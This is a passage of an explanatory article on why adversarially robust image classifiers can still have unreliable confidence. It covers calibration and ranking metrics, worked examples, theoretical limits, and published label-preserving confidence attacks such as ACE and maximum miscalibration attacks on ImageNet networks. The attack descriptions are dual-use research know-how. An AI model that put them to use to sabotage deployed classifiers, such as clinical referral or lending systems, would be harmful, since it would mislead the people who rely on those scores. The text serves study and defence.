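# Why robust predictions do not guarantee reliable confidence under adversarial perturbation

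## What do robustness and reliable confidence each mean?

A classifier is adversarially robust if its predictions stay correct when somebody makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Its confidence is reliable if the score that comes with each prediction matches the chance that the prediction is right, or at least tends to be higher for right predictions than for wrong ones. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto et al., 2024) notes that research on attacks, which has dealt mostly with the predicted label, often overlooks their effect on confidence. It shows that an attacker can badly distort confidence without changing accuracy, even in a model trained to withstand attacks.

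### Classifiers, labels and confidence

A classifier sorts inputs into $K$ classes. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, for which the input $x$ is a grid of pixel values. A neural network turns $x$ into $K$ numbers, one per class (the logits), and a last step, the softmax function, converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$f_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

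The label is the class with the largest probability, and the confidence is that probability, $p(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$. If a ten-class classifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.9, its label is "truck" and its confidence is 0.9. Softmax guarantees that the ten probabilities are positive and sum to 1, but it doesn't guarantee that predictions with confidence 0.9 are right nine times in ten, which has to be measured.

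### Threat models and robust accuracy

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to the input, chosen to harm the output. A threat model specifies how large the change may be and what the attacker knows. The size limit is $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ in some norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 of the 255 steps in 8-bit colour. If all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image change by that much, the $L_2$ norm is about 1.7, so a value of $\epsilon$ is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it refers to.

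The usual terms for an attacker's knowledge come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025). A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters. Researchers make the strong assumption of white-box access to test a system against the worst case.

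NIST describes an adversarial example as an input that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction. A label attack produces such inputs. A confidence attack is subject to the same kind of limit on the perturbation, but it distorts the model's confidence and leaves the predicted label unchanged. A confidence attack that targets calibration error is called a calibration attack.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It can overestimate worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack may find perturbations that the stated one missed. For each input, a certification method proves a radius within which no perturbation can change the predicted label. Certified accuracy at radius $R$ is the share of inputs that have the correct label and a radius of at least $R$. For a given norm and perturbation size, the true worst-case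 accuracy therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the robust accuracy. Neither measure takes confidence into account, so a prediction that stays correct counts the same whether its confidence is 0.99 or 0.3.

Adversarial training is a standard way to raise robust accuracy. Madry and colleagues gave it its usual form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), as a problem with an inner and an outer step:

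$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The inner step searches for a perturbation that makes the loss $L$ large for the true label $y$. It usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes a series of small changes to the input that increase the loss, and brings the input back into the permitted region whenever a change takes it outside. The outer step adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed input. According to *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022), Madry and colleagues also argued that a network robust to PGD becomes robust to a wide range of other attacks.

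### Calibration

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, split the estimation of uncertainty into two tasks: putting predictions in the right order, and giving them the right probabilities. Calibration is the second of these. A model has perfect top-label calibration if, for every confidence level $t$, a fraction $t$ of the predictions made at that level are right:

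$$P\big(\hat{y}(x) = y \mid p(x) = t\big) = t$$

Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that networks of several different designs were poorly calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later found that some newer families of image models were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the common measure. The evaluator divides the range of confidence into $M$ bins, often 15 of equal width, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighting by the number of predictions in it:

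$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier with $K = 10$ makes ten predictions. Eight are right, each with confidence 0.9, and two are wrong, each with confidence 0.4. The eight fall into one bin, with accuracy 1 and a gap of 0.1. The two fall into another, with accuracy 0 and a gap of 0.4. So

$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.16.$$

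The average confidence over all ten predictions is 0.8, the same as the accuracy. A single wide bin would therefore have given an ECE of zero, because the underconfidence of the right predictions would have cancelled the overconfidence of the wrong ones. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar et al., 2019) proves that binning underestimates the true calibration error, sometimes severely, and that the estimate rises with more bins. A low published ECE is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks.

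The Brier score needs no bins. In its top-label form it is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, with $c_n = 1$ for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} (c_n - p_n)^2$$

For the ten predictions this comes to $0.8 \times 0.1^2 + 0.2 \times 0.4^2 = 0.04$. Some papers compute the score over all $K$ probabilities instead, and their values are not comparable with the top-label ones.

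### Ranking and selective prediction

Many users of a classifier only need to know which of its predictions to trust. In selective prediction, the classifier returns a label when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains or passes the case to someone else. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve. Geifman and his co-authors plotted one for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network's error rate was about 29% when it answered on every test image and about 6% when it answered only on the half where it was more confident.

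The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) condenses the curve into one number. With the predictions in order from most to least confident, let $R_k$ be the error rate among the first $k$. Then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k,$$

and lower is better. In the ten-prediction example the most confident 20% contain no errors, and neither do the most confident 80%. Errors come in only at the ninth and tenth places, where $R_9 = 1/9$ and $R_{10} = 2/10$, so the AURC is about 0.031. No ordering of eight right and two wrong predictions can do better.

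AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also measures this ability. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, as in the example, and 0.5 means that confidence does no better than chance at distinguishing correct predictions from wrong ones. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) reports values from 0.77 to 0.88 across 523 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

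### Why a model can do well on one and badly on the other

Keep the ten labels as they are and give every prediction the same confidence, 0.8.

| | 0.9 when right, 0.4 when wrong | 0.8 for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0.16 | 0 |
| Top-label Brier score | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| AURC | 0.031 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |

(For tied scores the AURC here averages over random orderings, the convention in *ShiftGuard* (2026).)

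The constant score is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish errors from correct predictions. ECE compares average confidence with accuracy within groups of predictions, so it doesn't penalize giving right and wrong predictions the same score. The Brier score does, because it adds a refinement term to a calibration term. If $a(p)$ is the accuracy among predictions with confidence $p$, the calibration term is the average of $(p - a(p))^2$ and the refinement term is the average of $a(p)(1 - a(p))$. The original scores' Brier score of 0.04 comes entirely from the calibration term, while the constant score's 0.16 comes entirely from the refinement term.

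Whether miscalibration or a failure to separate right predictions from wrong ones matters more depends on the use. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives confidence 0.95, so its ECE is 0. Model B is right only 40% of the time and has an ECE of 0.4, but it gives 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who ignores every prediction with a score of 0.4 can follow Model B without ever losing, while each of Model A's predictions has a 5% chance of being wrong. A weather forecaster has to give a probability every day and cannot abstain, so calibration matters more there.

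Ranking and calibration can also diverge in real models. Across all 523 classifiers, those with better AUROC tended to have better ECE, but only loosely (a rank correlation of −0.44). Among the 28 models of one transformer family, XCiT, trained without a teacher network, those with better AUROC tended to have worse ECE. Good detection doesn't guarantee reliable ranking either. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) compared Android malware detectors month by month under several labelling budgets, and the detector with the best F1 score (a measure of detection performance) never had the most reliable ranking.

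Repairing calibration need not improve the ranking, because any strictly increasing rescaling of the confidence keeps the predictions in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that, at a given coverage, the classifier then answers on the same inputs and makes the same errors. In the ten-prediction example, changing 0.9 to 1 and 0.4 to 0 reduces the ECE to zero but leaves AURC and AUROC unchanged.

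Temperature scaling, the most widely used recalibration method, is a partial exception. It divides all logits by one positive number $T$, which never changes the label but can change the order of inputs by confidence. Suppose input A has probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 for two classes and almost zero for the other eight, while input B has 0.46 for one class and 0.06 for each of the other nine. With $T = 0.5$, A's confidence rises to about 0.54 and B's to about 0.87, so B now ranks above A. Researchers disagree about how much this helps in practice. Galil and colleagues found large, consistent gains in AUROC. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and found better ECE but hardly any gain in selective prediction, and they argue the effect is inherently limited.

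According to *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), AURC depends on both the model's base error rate and the quality of its ranking. AURC is an average of error rates, so it rises when accuracy falls, even if the ranking is no worse. A model that gives every prediction the same score has no ranking ability, but its AURC is 0.2 if its accuracy is 80% and 0.8 if its accuracy is 20%. In the share-price example, Model B ranks its predictions perfectly but has an AURC of about 0.23, compared with 0.05 for Model A. The figure for Model B comes from the formula that Geifman and colleagues give for the best possible ordering.

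Excess AURC subtracts the best value attainable at the model's error rate. This removes only part of the problem, since the two constant-score models still have excess AURCs of about 0.18 and 0.32. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) repeats the objection. The problem doesn't arise for a confidence attack on a single model, because the predicted labels and error rate stay fixed and any rise in AURC comes from worse ranking. It does arise when an ordinary model is compared with an adversarially trained one of different accuracy.

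### Who is harmed when only the confidence is wrong

Some medical decisions depend on a model's confidence. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) evaluates a classifier of cervical smears that keeps its most confident predictions and defers the rest. A clinic could do the same with photographs of skin and ten possible diagnoses, accepting any diagnosis with a confidence of 0.8 or more and referring the other patients to a doctor. With the ten predictions above, eight patients would get a correct diagnosis immediately, and the two wrong diagnoses, each with a confidence of 0.4, would go to a doctor who could correct them.

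Now suppose the predicted labels stay the same, so the classifier is still 80% accurate, but its confidence scores become unreliable. A patient wrongly diagnosed with a confidence of 0.85 goes home without a doctor checking the picture. Another patient, correctly diagnosed with a confidence of 0.5, waits for an unnecessary appointment and delays people who need one.

An attacker may want to change a model's confidence without changing its predictions. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a lender that grants loans only when its model predicts repayment with high confidence. A rival who wanted to bankrupt the lender could raise the model's confidence for applicants it wrongly predicts will repay. The lender would approve those loans and bear the losses, and checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the attack.

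## Why can confidence change when the label cannot?

The attack on the lender works because the label depends only on which class has the largest score, while the confidence also depends on how far that score is ahead of the others. An attacker can therefore change the confidence without changing the label.

### How much confidence can vary under one label

The largest of $K$ probabilities that sum to 1 can't be less than $1/K$, since the total would then fall short of 1, and it can't be more than 1. Any value in between is possible under the same label. With ten classes, a prediction of "truck" can have a confidence just above 0.1, with the other nine classes close behind, or just below 1. (At exactly 0.1 all ten classes tie, and softmax never quite reaches 1 with finite logits, so a network can only approach the two ends.)

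With two classes the range is 0.5 to 1, and confidence depends on a single number, the margin $m$ by which the winning logit exceeds the other. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the larger exponential gives the sigmoid function:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Suppose the margin is 6 and no permitted perturbation can reduce it by more than 5.5. The margin then never falls below 0.5, so the label provably cannot change, but the confidence can fall from 0.998 to 0.62. Most of this drop happens when the margin is already small. Reducing the margin from 6 to 3 lowers the confidence by less than 0.05, and reducing it from 3 to 0.5 lowers the confidence by another 0.33.

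More classes leave more room. If $m$ is now the margin over the runner-up, confidence can lie anywhere in the range

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-m}} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

Confidence is at the upper end of the range when only the top class and the runner-up have non-negligible probability, and at the lower end when all the other classes tie with the runner-up. For ten classes and a margin of 0.5, the range is 0.15 to 0.62.

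This affects how an attacker should lower confidence. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, reduce the difference between the two largest probabilities. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, object that confidence reaches its minimum only when all classes are equally probable. If two of ten classes have probability 0.5 and the rest have zero, the two largest probabilities are equal, but confidence is still five times the minimum of 0.1. Their attack therefore moves the model's output toward a uniform distribution by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

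### Robust labels and calibrated confidence are independent

Temperature scaling extends the argument from one input to a whole classifier. Since dividing the logits by $T$ never changes a label, on perturbed inputs or original ones, a perturbation that changed the label before the division still changes it afterwards, and one that didn't still doesn't. The rescaled classifier therefore has the same accuracy as the original and the same true worst-case accuracy, for every norm and every $\epsilon$. (Measured robust accuracy can rise, because an extreme temperature can weaken the gradients that an attack follows.)

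The confidence, however, can take almost any value as $T$ changes. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that the probabilities approach a uniform distribution as $T$ grows, and that the top class's probability approaches 1 as $T$ shrinks towards 0, provided there is no tie for first place. Between these limits, the top probability rises steadily as $T$ falls.

Suppose a ten-class classifier has 80% accuracy, and on every input its top logit is 6 and the others are 0. Its confidence is always 0.98, so its ECE is 0.18. At a temperature of $T = 1.67$, the confidence is 0.80 and the ECE is zero. At $T = 100$, the confidence is 0.11 and the ECE is 0.69. All three versions give the same labels under every possible perturbation.

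Low confidence therefore does not prove that a label is fragile. In the two-class example, $T = 12$ shrinks both the margin, from 6 to 0.5, and the largest possible reduction in that margin, from 5.5 to about 0.46, so the label is exactly as safe as before.

A badly chosen temperature can cause this kind of damage without an attacker. Practitioners usually choose $T$ by minimising cross-entropy, the usual training loss, on a separate set of labelled examples. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the classifier makes no mistakes on that set, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0, so the procedure pushes every confidence towards 1. This can easily happen when the set is too small. A classifier that is right 80% of the time in use would then have an ECE of 0.2, and the problem would not show in its labels, because rescaling leaves them unchanged. One remedy they describe is to forbid temperatures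 below 1, so that rescaling can never make the classifier more confident.

Temperature does not affect accuracy, so two classifiers can differ in calibration only because one has larger logits overall. Because such differences can hide other trends, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compares models with and without temperature scaling.

A single temperature moves the confidence on all inputs in the same direction. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits preserves every label, but nonlinear methods allow more kinds of adjustment. For example, some researchers have used a neural network to compute a separate temperature for each input. This also preserves the labels, because each input's logits are all divided by the same positive number. If an input has a clear top class, then for each confidence between $1/K$ and 1, exactly one temperature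 produces it. So even a classifier's labels on every possible input do not restrict its confidence beyond that range.

This makes it possible to construct both of the awkward cases:

- **Robust labels, fragile confidence.** Start with the classifier above and suppose that no permitted perturbation changes any of its labels. Set the temperature to 1.67 on the original inputs and let it rise to 100 a short distance away from each. The classifier is calibrated on ordinary data, but a small perturbation cuts its confidence from 0.80 to 0.11.
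- **Fragile labels, calibrated confidence.** Start instead with a classifier that has 80% accuracy and whose every label a small perturbation can change. Choose temperatures that give each original input a confidence of 0.8. Its ECE on ordinary data is zero, while its worst-case accuracy may be as low as zero.

A classifier can have both robust predictions and reliable confidence and still be useless. Suppose ten classes are equally common and a classifier labels every input "cat" with a confidence of 0.1. It is right 10% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, and no perturbation can change its label or its confidence.

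Ordinary accuracy is also a poor guide to calibration. Emde and colleagues give a two-class example in which every prediction has a confidence of 0.5. The ECE is 0.5 whether all the predictions are right (accuracy 1) or all are wrong (accuracy 0). When all are right, raising their confidence to 1 reduces the ECE to zero without changing accuracy.

These constructions show what is possible, but trained networks might still tend to improve in both respects together. Early evidence on ordinary accuracy was discouraging, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported in 2017 that networks had become less well calibrated even as they made fewer classification errors.

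### Stable accuracy and stable labels

Accuracy can stay the same under attack even when some predicted labels change. In the previous section's example, eight of ten predictions were right with a confidence of 0.9, and two were wrong with a confidence of 0.4. If an attacker makes two of the right predictions wrong and both of the wrong ones right, without altering any confidence score, accuracy is still 80%. But the two errors now have a confidence of 0.9, and two of the correct predictions have a confidence of 0.4. As a result, the ECE rises from 0.16 to 0.24, and AUROC falls from 1 to 0.375.

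This is a label attack whose effects on accuracy happen to cancel. A confidence attack has to satisfy a stricter condition, which applies to each input separately:

$$\hat{y}(x_i + \delta_i) = \hat{y}(x_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Obadinma and colleagues keep the label fixed by discarding any proposed edit to the input that would change the label, then continuing the search. Emde and colleagues check before each step whether it would change the label, and stop the search if it would. Under both methods, even a wrong prediction must keep the same wrong label, so comparing labels before and after the attack shows no difference.

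Robust accuracy can equal ordinary accuracy even when an attack changes some predicted labels. In that case, the attack has made no correct prediction wrong, but it may have changed some wrong predictions to other wrong labels.

### How large can the calibration error become?

Suppose a classifier has accuracy $q$ and an attacker can move the confidence on every input to either end of its range without changing the label. This ignores the limit on perturbation size, so it gives the worst damage possible when the only constraint is that labels stay fixed. The attacker has three obvious strategies.

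Driving all confidence down to $1/K$ puts every prediction in one bin with accuracy $q$, so the ECE is $|q - 1/K|$. Driving all confidence up to 1 gives an ECE of $1 - q$. The most harmful strategy depends on whether each prediction is right. If the attacker drives right predictions down to $1/K$ and wrong ones up to 1, a share $q$ of predictions has a gap of $1 - 1/K$ and the rest have a gap of 1:

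$$\text{ECE} = q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

Obadinma and colleagues, who call this a maximum miscalibration attack, prove that it attains the highest possible ECE. In any bin, the gap between accuracy and average confidence can't exceed the average distance between each prediction's confidence and its correctness (1 or 0). That distance is at most $1 - 1/K$ for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Averaging over all predictions again gives $1 - q/K$, so ECE can't exceed this value. The attack reaches this limit as long as $1/K$ and 1 fall into different bins.

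For a classifier with 80% accuracy, the limits are:

| Attacker's strategy | Limit on ECE | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All confidence down | $\lvert q - 1/K\rvert$ | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| All confidence up | $1 - q$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Right down, wrong up | $1 - q/K$ | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.992 |

An attacker who could also change labels could make every prediction wrong with a confidence of 1, for an ECE of 1. Keeping the labels fixed therefore lowers the worst case by only $q/K$, which is 0.08 for ten classes and 0.008 for a hundred. Real attacks do less damage because the perturbation has to stay small and the search has to end. The strongest attack by Obadinma and colleagues on one network with 100 classes reached an ECE of 0.61, where the limit was about 0.99.

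The classifier's accuracy determines which of the simpler strategies does more harm. With ten classes, driving all confidence down is worse if the classifier is right more than 55% of the time, and driving it all up is worse otherwise. An accurate, well-calibrated classifier starts with high confidence, which can fall much further than it can rise.

Dang and colleagues derive the same limit, $q - 1/K$ when accuracy is at least $1/K$, for attacks that lower confidence in graph neural networks. These models classify the nodes of a network, such as bank accounts linked by payments. They conclude that higher accuracy and more classes both make a model more vulnerable. For attacks that lower confidence, this follows from the formula.

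Their limit for attacks that raise confidence, $\frac{1}{K}[(K-2)q + 1]$, is harder to accept. It also increases with accuracy, but a ten-class model that is always right with a confidence of 1 has a top-label ECE of zero, and the formula gives 0.9. Under the definition of ECE used here, the limit is $1 - q$, so higher accuracy protects against overconfidence. Their measurements don't support the formula either. It gives at least 0.5 for any model with 80% accuracy, while their overconfidence attacks on four datasets produced errors between 0.018 and 0.088.

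An attacker needs to know only the model's predictions to raise or lower all confidence, but the maximum miscalibration attack requires the true label of every input, because the attacker must know which predictions to push up and which to push down. A rival of the lender might know more than the lender about some applicants but is unlikely to know more about all of them, so the limit of $1 - q/K$ is best read as a worst case.

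### The ten predictions after an attack

The two confidence values in the ten-prediction example don't have to reach their extremes to cause serious harm. Suppose an attacker merely swaps them, so that the eight right predictions have a confidence of 0.4 and the two wrong ones 0.9. Then

$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.66$$

and

$$\text{Brier} = 0.8 \times 0.6^2 + 0.2 \times 0.9^2 = 0.45.$$

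The table compares this with the original scores and with the worst that ten classes allow.

| | 0.9 when right, 0.4 when wrong | 0.4 when right, 0.9 when wrong | 0.1 when right, 1 when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Top-label Brier score | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Errors among the most confident 20% | none | all | all |
| AURC | 0.031 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
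| AUROC | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the swap, both errors rank above every correct prediction, which is the worst ranking a confidence attack could produce. Pushing the scores further apart makes calibration worse but does not change AURC or AUROC. With its threshold of 0.8, the skin clinic would accept both wrong diagnoses and refer all eight correct ones to a doctor.

In this example, the swapped scores still perfectly separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, but in reverse. Someone who knew about the attack could recover the original ranking by reversing the order of the scores. A clinic that chose its threshold on unperturbed photographs would have no reason to do that.

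### What a stable label does rule out

If the label can't change, neither can its correctness. A right prediction stays right, and the attacker can harm it only by lowering its confidence. A wrong one stays wrong, and the harm comes from raising its confidence. Emde and colleagues use this fact to calculate the worst possible Brier score when each confidence has a known lower limit $l_n$ and upper limit $u_n$:

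$$\text{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{n\ \text{right}} (1 - l_n)^2 + \sum_{n\ \text{wrong}} u_n^2\right]$$

If only the labels are fixed, confidence can range from $1/K$ to 1, and the Brier score for the ten predictions could reach the 0.85 in the table. If perturbations also can't move any confidence by more than 0.05, the right predictions stay at 0.85 or above and the wrong ones at 0.45 or below. The Brier score then can't exceed about 0.06, and the right predictions still rank above the wrong ones. Almost all of this protection comes from limiting how far confidence can move.

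Such limits follow if the scores can't vary too fast. In the two-class case, let $L$ be the most that the margin $m$ can change per unit of perturbation. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ then changes the margin by at most $L\epsilon$, so the label is safe if $m > L\epsilon$, and the confidence stays between the sigmoid of $m - L\epsilon$ and the sigmoid of $m + L\epsilon$. With a margin of 6, the confidence can fall to 0.62, as described earlier, if $L\epsilon$ is 5.5, but it stays above 0.99 if $L\epsilon$ is 1. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the confidence can't change by more than $L\epsilon/4$, whatever the margin.

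A similar limit holds for smoothed classifiers, which average a network's output over many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the averaged confidence is $p(x)$, Emde and colleagues use the bound

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p(x)) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \le p(x + \delta) \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p(x)) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

for every perturbation with $L_2$ norm up to $R$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (This leaves out the sampling error from using a finite number of noisy copies.) Take a prediction with a confidence of 0.9. If $R$ equals $\sigma$, the confidence may fall to 0.61, which is still more than half, so the same class remains on top. The bound in fact guarantees the label up to a radius of about $1.28\sigma$. For the clinic's threshold of 0.8 the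 guarantee is much weaker: the confidence is certain to stay above it only up to about $0.44\sigma$, roughly a third of the radius for the label.

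## How much can an attacker distort confidence in ordinary image classifiers without changing a label?

Ordinary networks have no useful guarantee on how fast their scores can change, so researchers have attacked them to measure how far their confidence can be distorted. Since 2021, three groups have attacked image classifiers without changing any predicted label. On ImageNet, one attack made a network more confident in its wrong predictions than in its right ones. Other attacks raised calibration error more than tenfold. All the networks in this section had standard training, without adversarial examples.

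### The common form of the attacks

Each attack searches for a perturbation that minimises some function $M$ of the model's output under two constraints:

$$\min_{\delta} \; M(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y}(x+\delta) = \hat{y}(x)$$

A label attack has only the first constraint. The choice of $M$ determines whether the confidence rises or falls. To raise it, Obadinma and colleagues minimise $1 - p(x+\delta)$, and to lower it they minimise the gap between the two largest probabilities. Emde and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of a given label's probability. Their four attack variants raise or lower this loss for either the predicted label or the true one.

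The published attacks differ mainly in how they treat right and wrong predictions.

| Confidence in right predictions | Confidence in wrong predictions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Underconfidence attack; lowering the predicted label's probability |
| Up | Up | Overconfidence attack; raising the predicted label's probability |
| Down | Up | ACE; maximum miscalibration attack; lowering the true label's probability |
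| To a random target | To a random target | Random confidence attack |
| Up | Down | Raising the true label's probability |

Lowering the true label's probability reduces the model's confidence when its prediction is correct, but can increase it when the prediction is wrong. The probability taken from the true label moves to the other classes, which include the wrong label the model already prefers.

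These attacks can succeed with smaller perturbations than label attacks because they don't have to reach the decision boundary, where two classes tie. A two-class prediction with a confidence of 0.9 has a margin of 2.2 between its logits. An attacker has to remove the whole margin to change the label, but only 0.81, or 37% of it, to push the confidence below the skin clinic's threshold of 0.8. The advantage is smaller for a very confident prediction: from 0.99, the attacker has to remove 70% of the margin to get below the same threshold.

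An attacker who wants to spoil the ranking of predictions by confidence may need an even smaller perturbation. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that an attack on an image's label either succeeds or fails, whereas their attack partly succeeds as soon as one wrong prediction rises above one right prediction in confidence. A classifier that is right on 76% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images makes about 38,000 right predictions and 12,000 wrong ones, which form 456 million right-wrong pairs. AUROC falls slightly with each pair whose order the attack reverses.

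A confidence attack can also get a wrong label past a selective classifier, which rejects predictions with low confidence. When a label attack pushes an image just across the decision boundary, the wrong label has only a narrow lead, so its confidence may well be low and the classifier may reject it. A confidence attack can move an already misclassified image further from the boundary, raising its confidence above the rejection threshold.

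### Reversing the ranking on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv's Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) finds the direction in which a small change to the pixels would raise confidence fastest. It takes one step in that direction if the prediction is wrong and in the opposite direction if it is right. If the step would change the label, ACE halves it and tries again, and if no step size works, it leaves the image unchanged.

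In one example, a network correctly labelled a picture of a tank with high confidence and wrongly labelled a picture of binoculars as a tank with low confidence. After the attack, both labels were unchanged, but the network was more confident in its label for the binoculars.

The paper's black-box attacker knew nothing about the network's weights or design and could only query it for labels. The attacker chose the direction of each step using ten other networks, all ResNet50s. The targets were five convolutional networks in common use in 2021, and the confidence score was the softmax probability. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, as in the paper. Its second column gives the average value for randomly ordered predictions, which equals the error rate.

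| Network | Random order | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.0005$ | $\epsilon = 0.005$ | $\epsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 239.9 | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 |
| DenseNet161 | 228.5 | 66.8 | 81.0 | 209.8 | 359.7 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 223.3 | 69.1 | 78.8 | 185.1 | 300.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 281.5 | 89.7 | 104.3 | 236.9 | 317.8 |
| VGG16 | 265.2 | 80.5 | 93.7 | 207.8 | 298.2 |

ResNet50's AURC rose from 69.9 to 456.6 while its accuracy stayed at 76.01%. The worst possible AURC at that accuracy is about 582, which would require every wrong prediction to have higher confidence than every right one. At the largest $\epsilon$, all five networks ranked their predictions worse than chance. Averaged over all cut-offs, a user who kept only the most confident predictions would have had a higher error rate than one who chose images at random.

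An $\epsilon$ of 0.05 allows each pixel value to change by almost 13 of the 255 steps in 8-bit colour, more than the 8 steps usual in robustness research. But ACE often had to make a smaller change to preserve the label, and its average change on ResNet50 was 0.021, or about 5 steps. At $\epsilon = 0.005$, just over one step, ResNet50 already ranked its predictions far worse than chance, while the other four classifiers were still somewhat better than chance. The smallest $\epsilon$ doubled ResNet50's AURC with changes of about an eighth of a step. Rounding would erase most changes that small if the attacker had to send the image as an ordinary 8-bit file.

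The attack probably affected ResNet50 most because the attacker's ten networks shared its design. Galil and El-Yaniv saw the same pattern when they attacked an ensemble: networks with a matching design were more useful for crafting the attack than networks with other designs. The results for the other four networks therefore better represent an attacker who doesn't know what kind of model is in use.

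Larger perturbations sometimes did less harm. When VGG16 answered on more than 60% of images, its error rate was higher at $\epsilon = 0.005$ than at 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that one long step can overshoot, and suggest taking many short steps instead. The later attacks by Obadinma and colleagues and by Emde and colleagues search in multiple steps.

ResNet50's Brier score also worsens, rising from 0.336 to 0.656. These values are too high for the top-label form, so the score almost certainly covers all 1,000 class probabilities.

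A white-box attacker, who can use the network itself to compute the right direction, did far more damage with the same small perturbation. At $\epsilon = 0.005$, almost all of EfficientNetB0's 20% most confident predictions were wrong, according to the caption of its risk-coverage curve. The paper's introduction instead states that "approximately 20% of the model's most confident predictions were wrong", which would be a much lower error rate. The caption is more likely to be correct, because the paper elsewhere compares this curve to the worst case, in which all of the 22% most confident predictions are wrong.

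EfficientNetB0 misclassifies 22.3% of the images, so on this reading the attack moved nearly all of the model's errors to the top of the ranking. That implies an AURC of roughly 500 on the table's scale, compared with 185.1 for the black-box attack at the same $\epsilon$.

### Raising, lowering and randomising confidence

ACE shows how an attack affects the confidence ranking, while Obadinma and colleagues measured calibration. They compared underconfidence, overconfidence, maximum miscalibration and random confidence attacks on the same networks. The random confidence attack draws a target between $1/K$ and 1 for each image and moves the confidence towards it. The resulting scores look less extreme than those from the other attacks, but they carry little information about which predictions are right.

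In the main experiments, the attacker could submit images and read the class probabilities but could not see inside the network. The attack adapted Square Attack, a method that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that help. It ran for up to 1,000 rounds per image, within an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05. The researchers attacked 500 test images per dataset and repeated the experiment with three training runs of each model.

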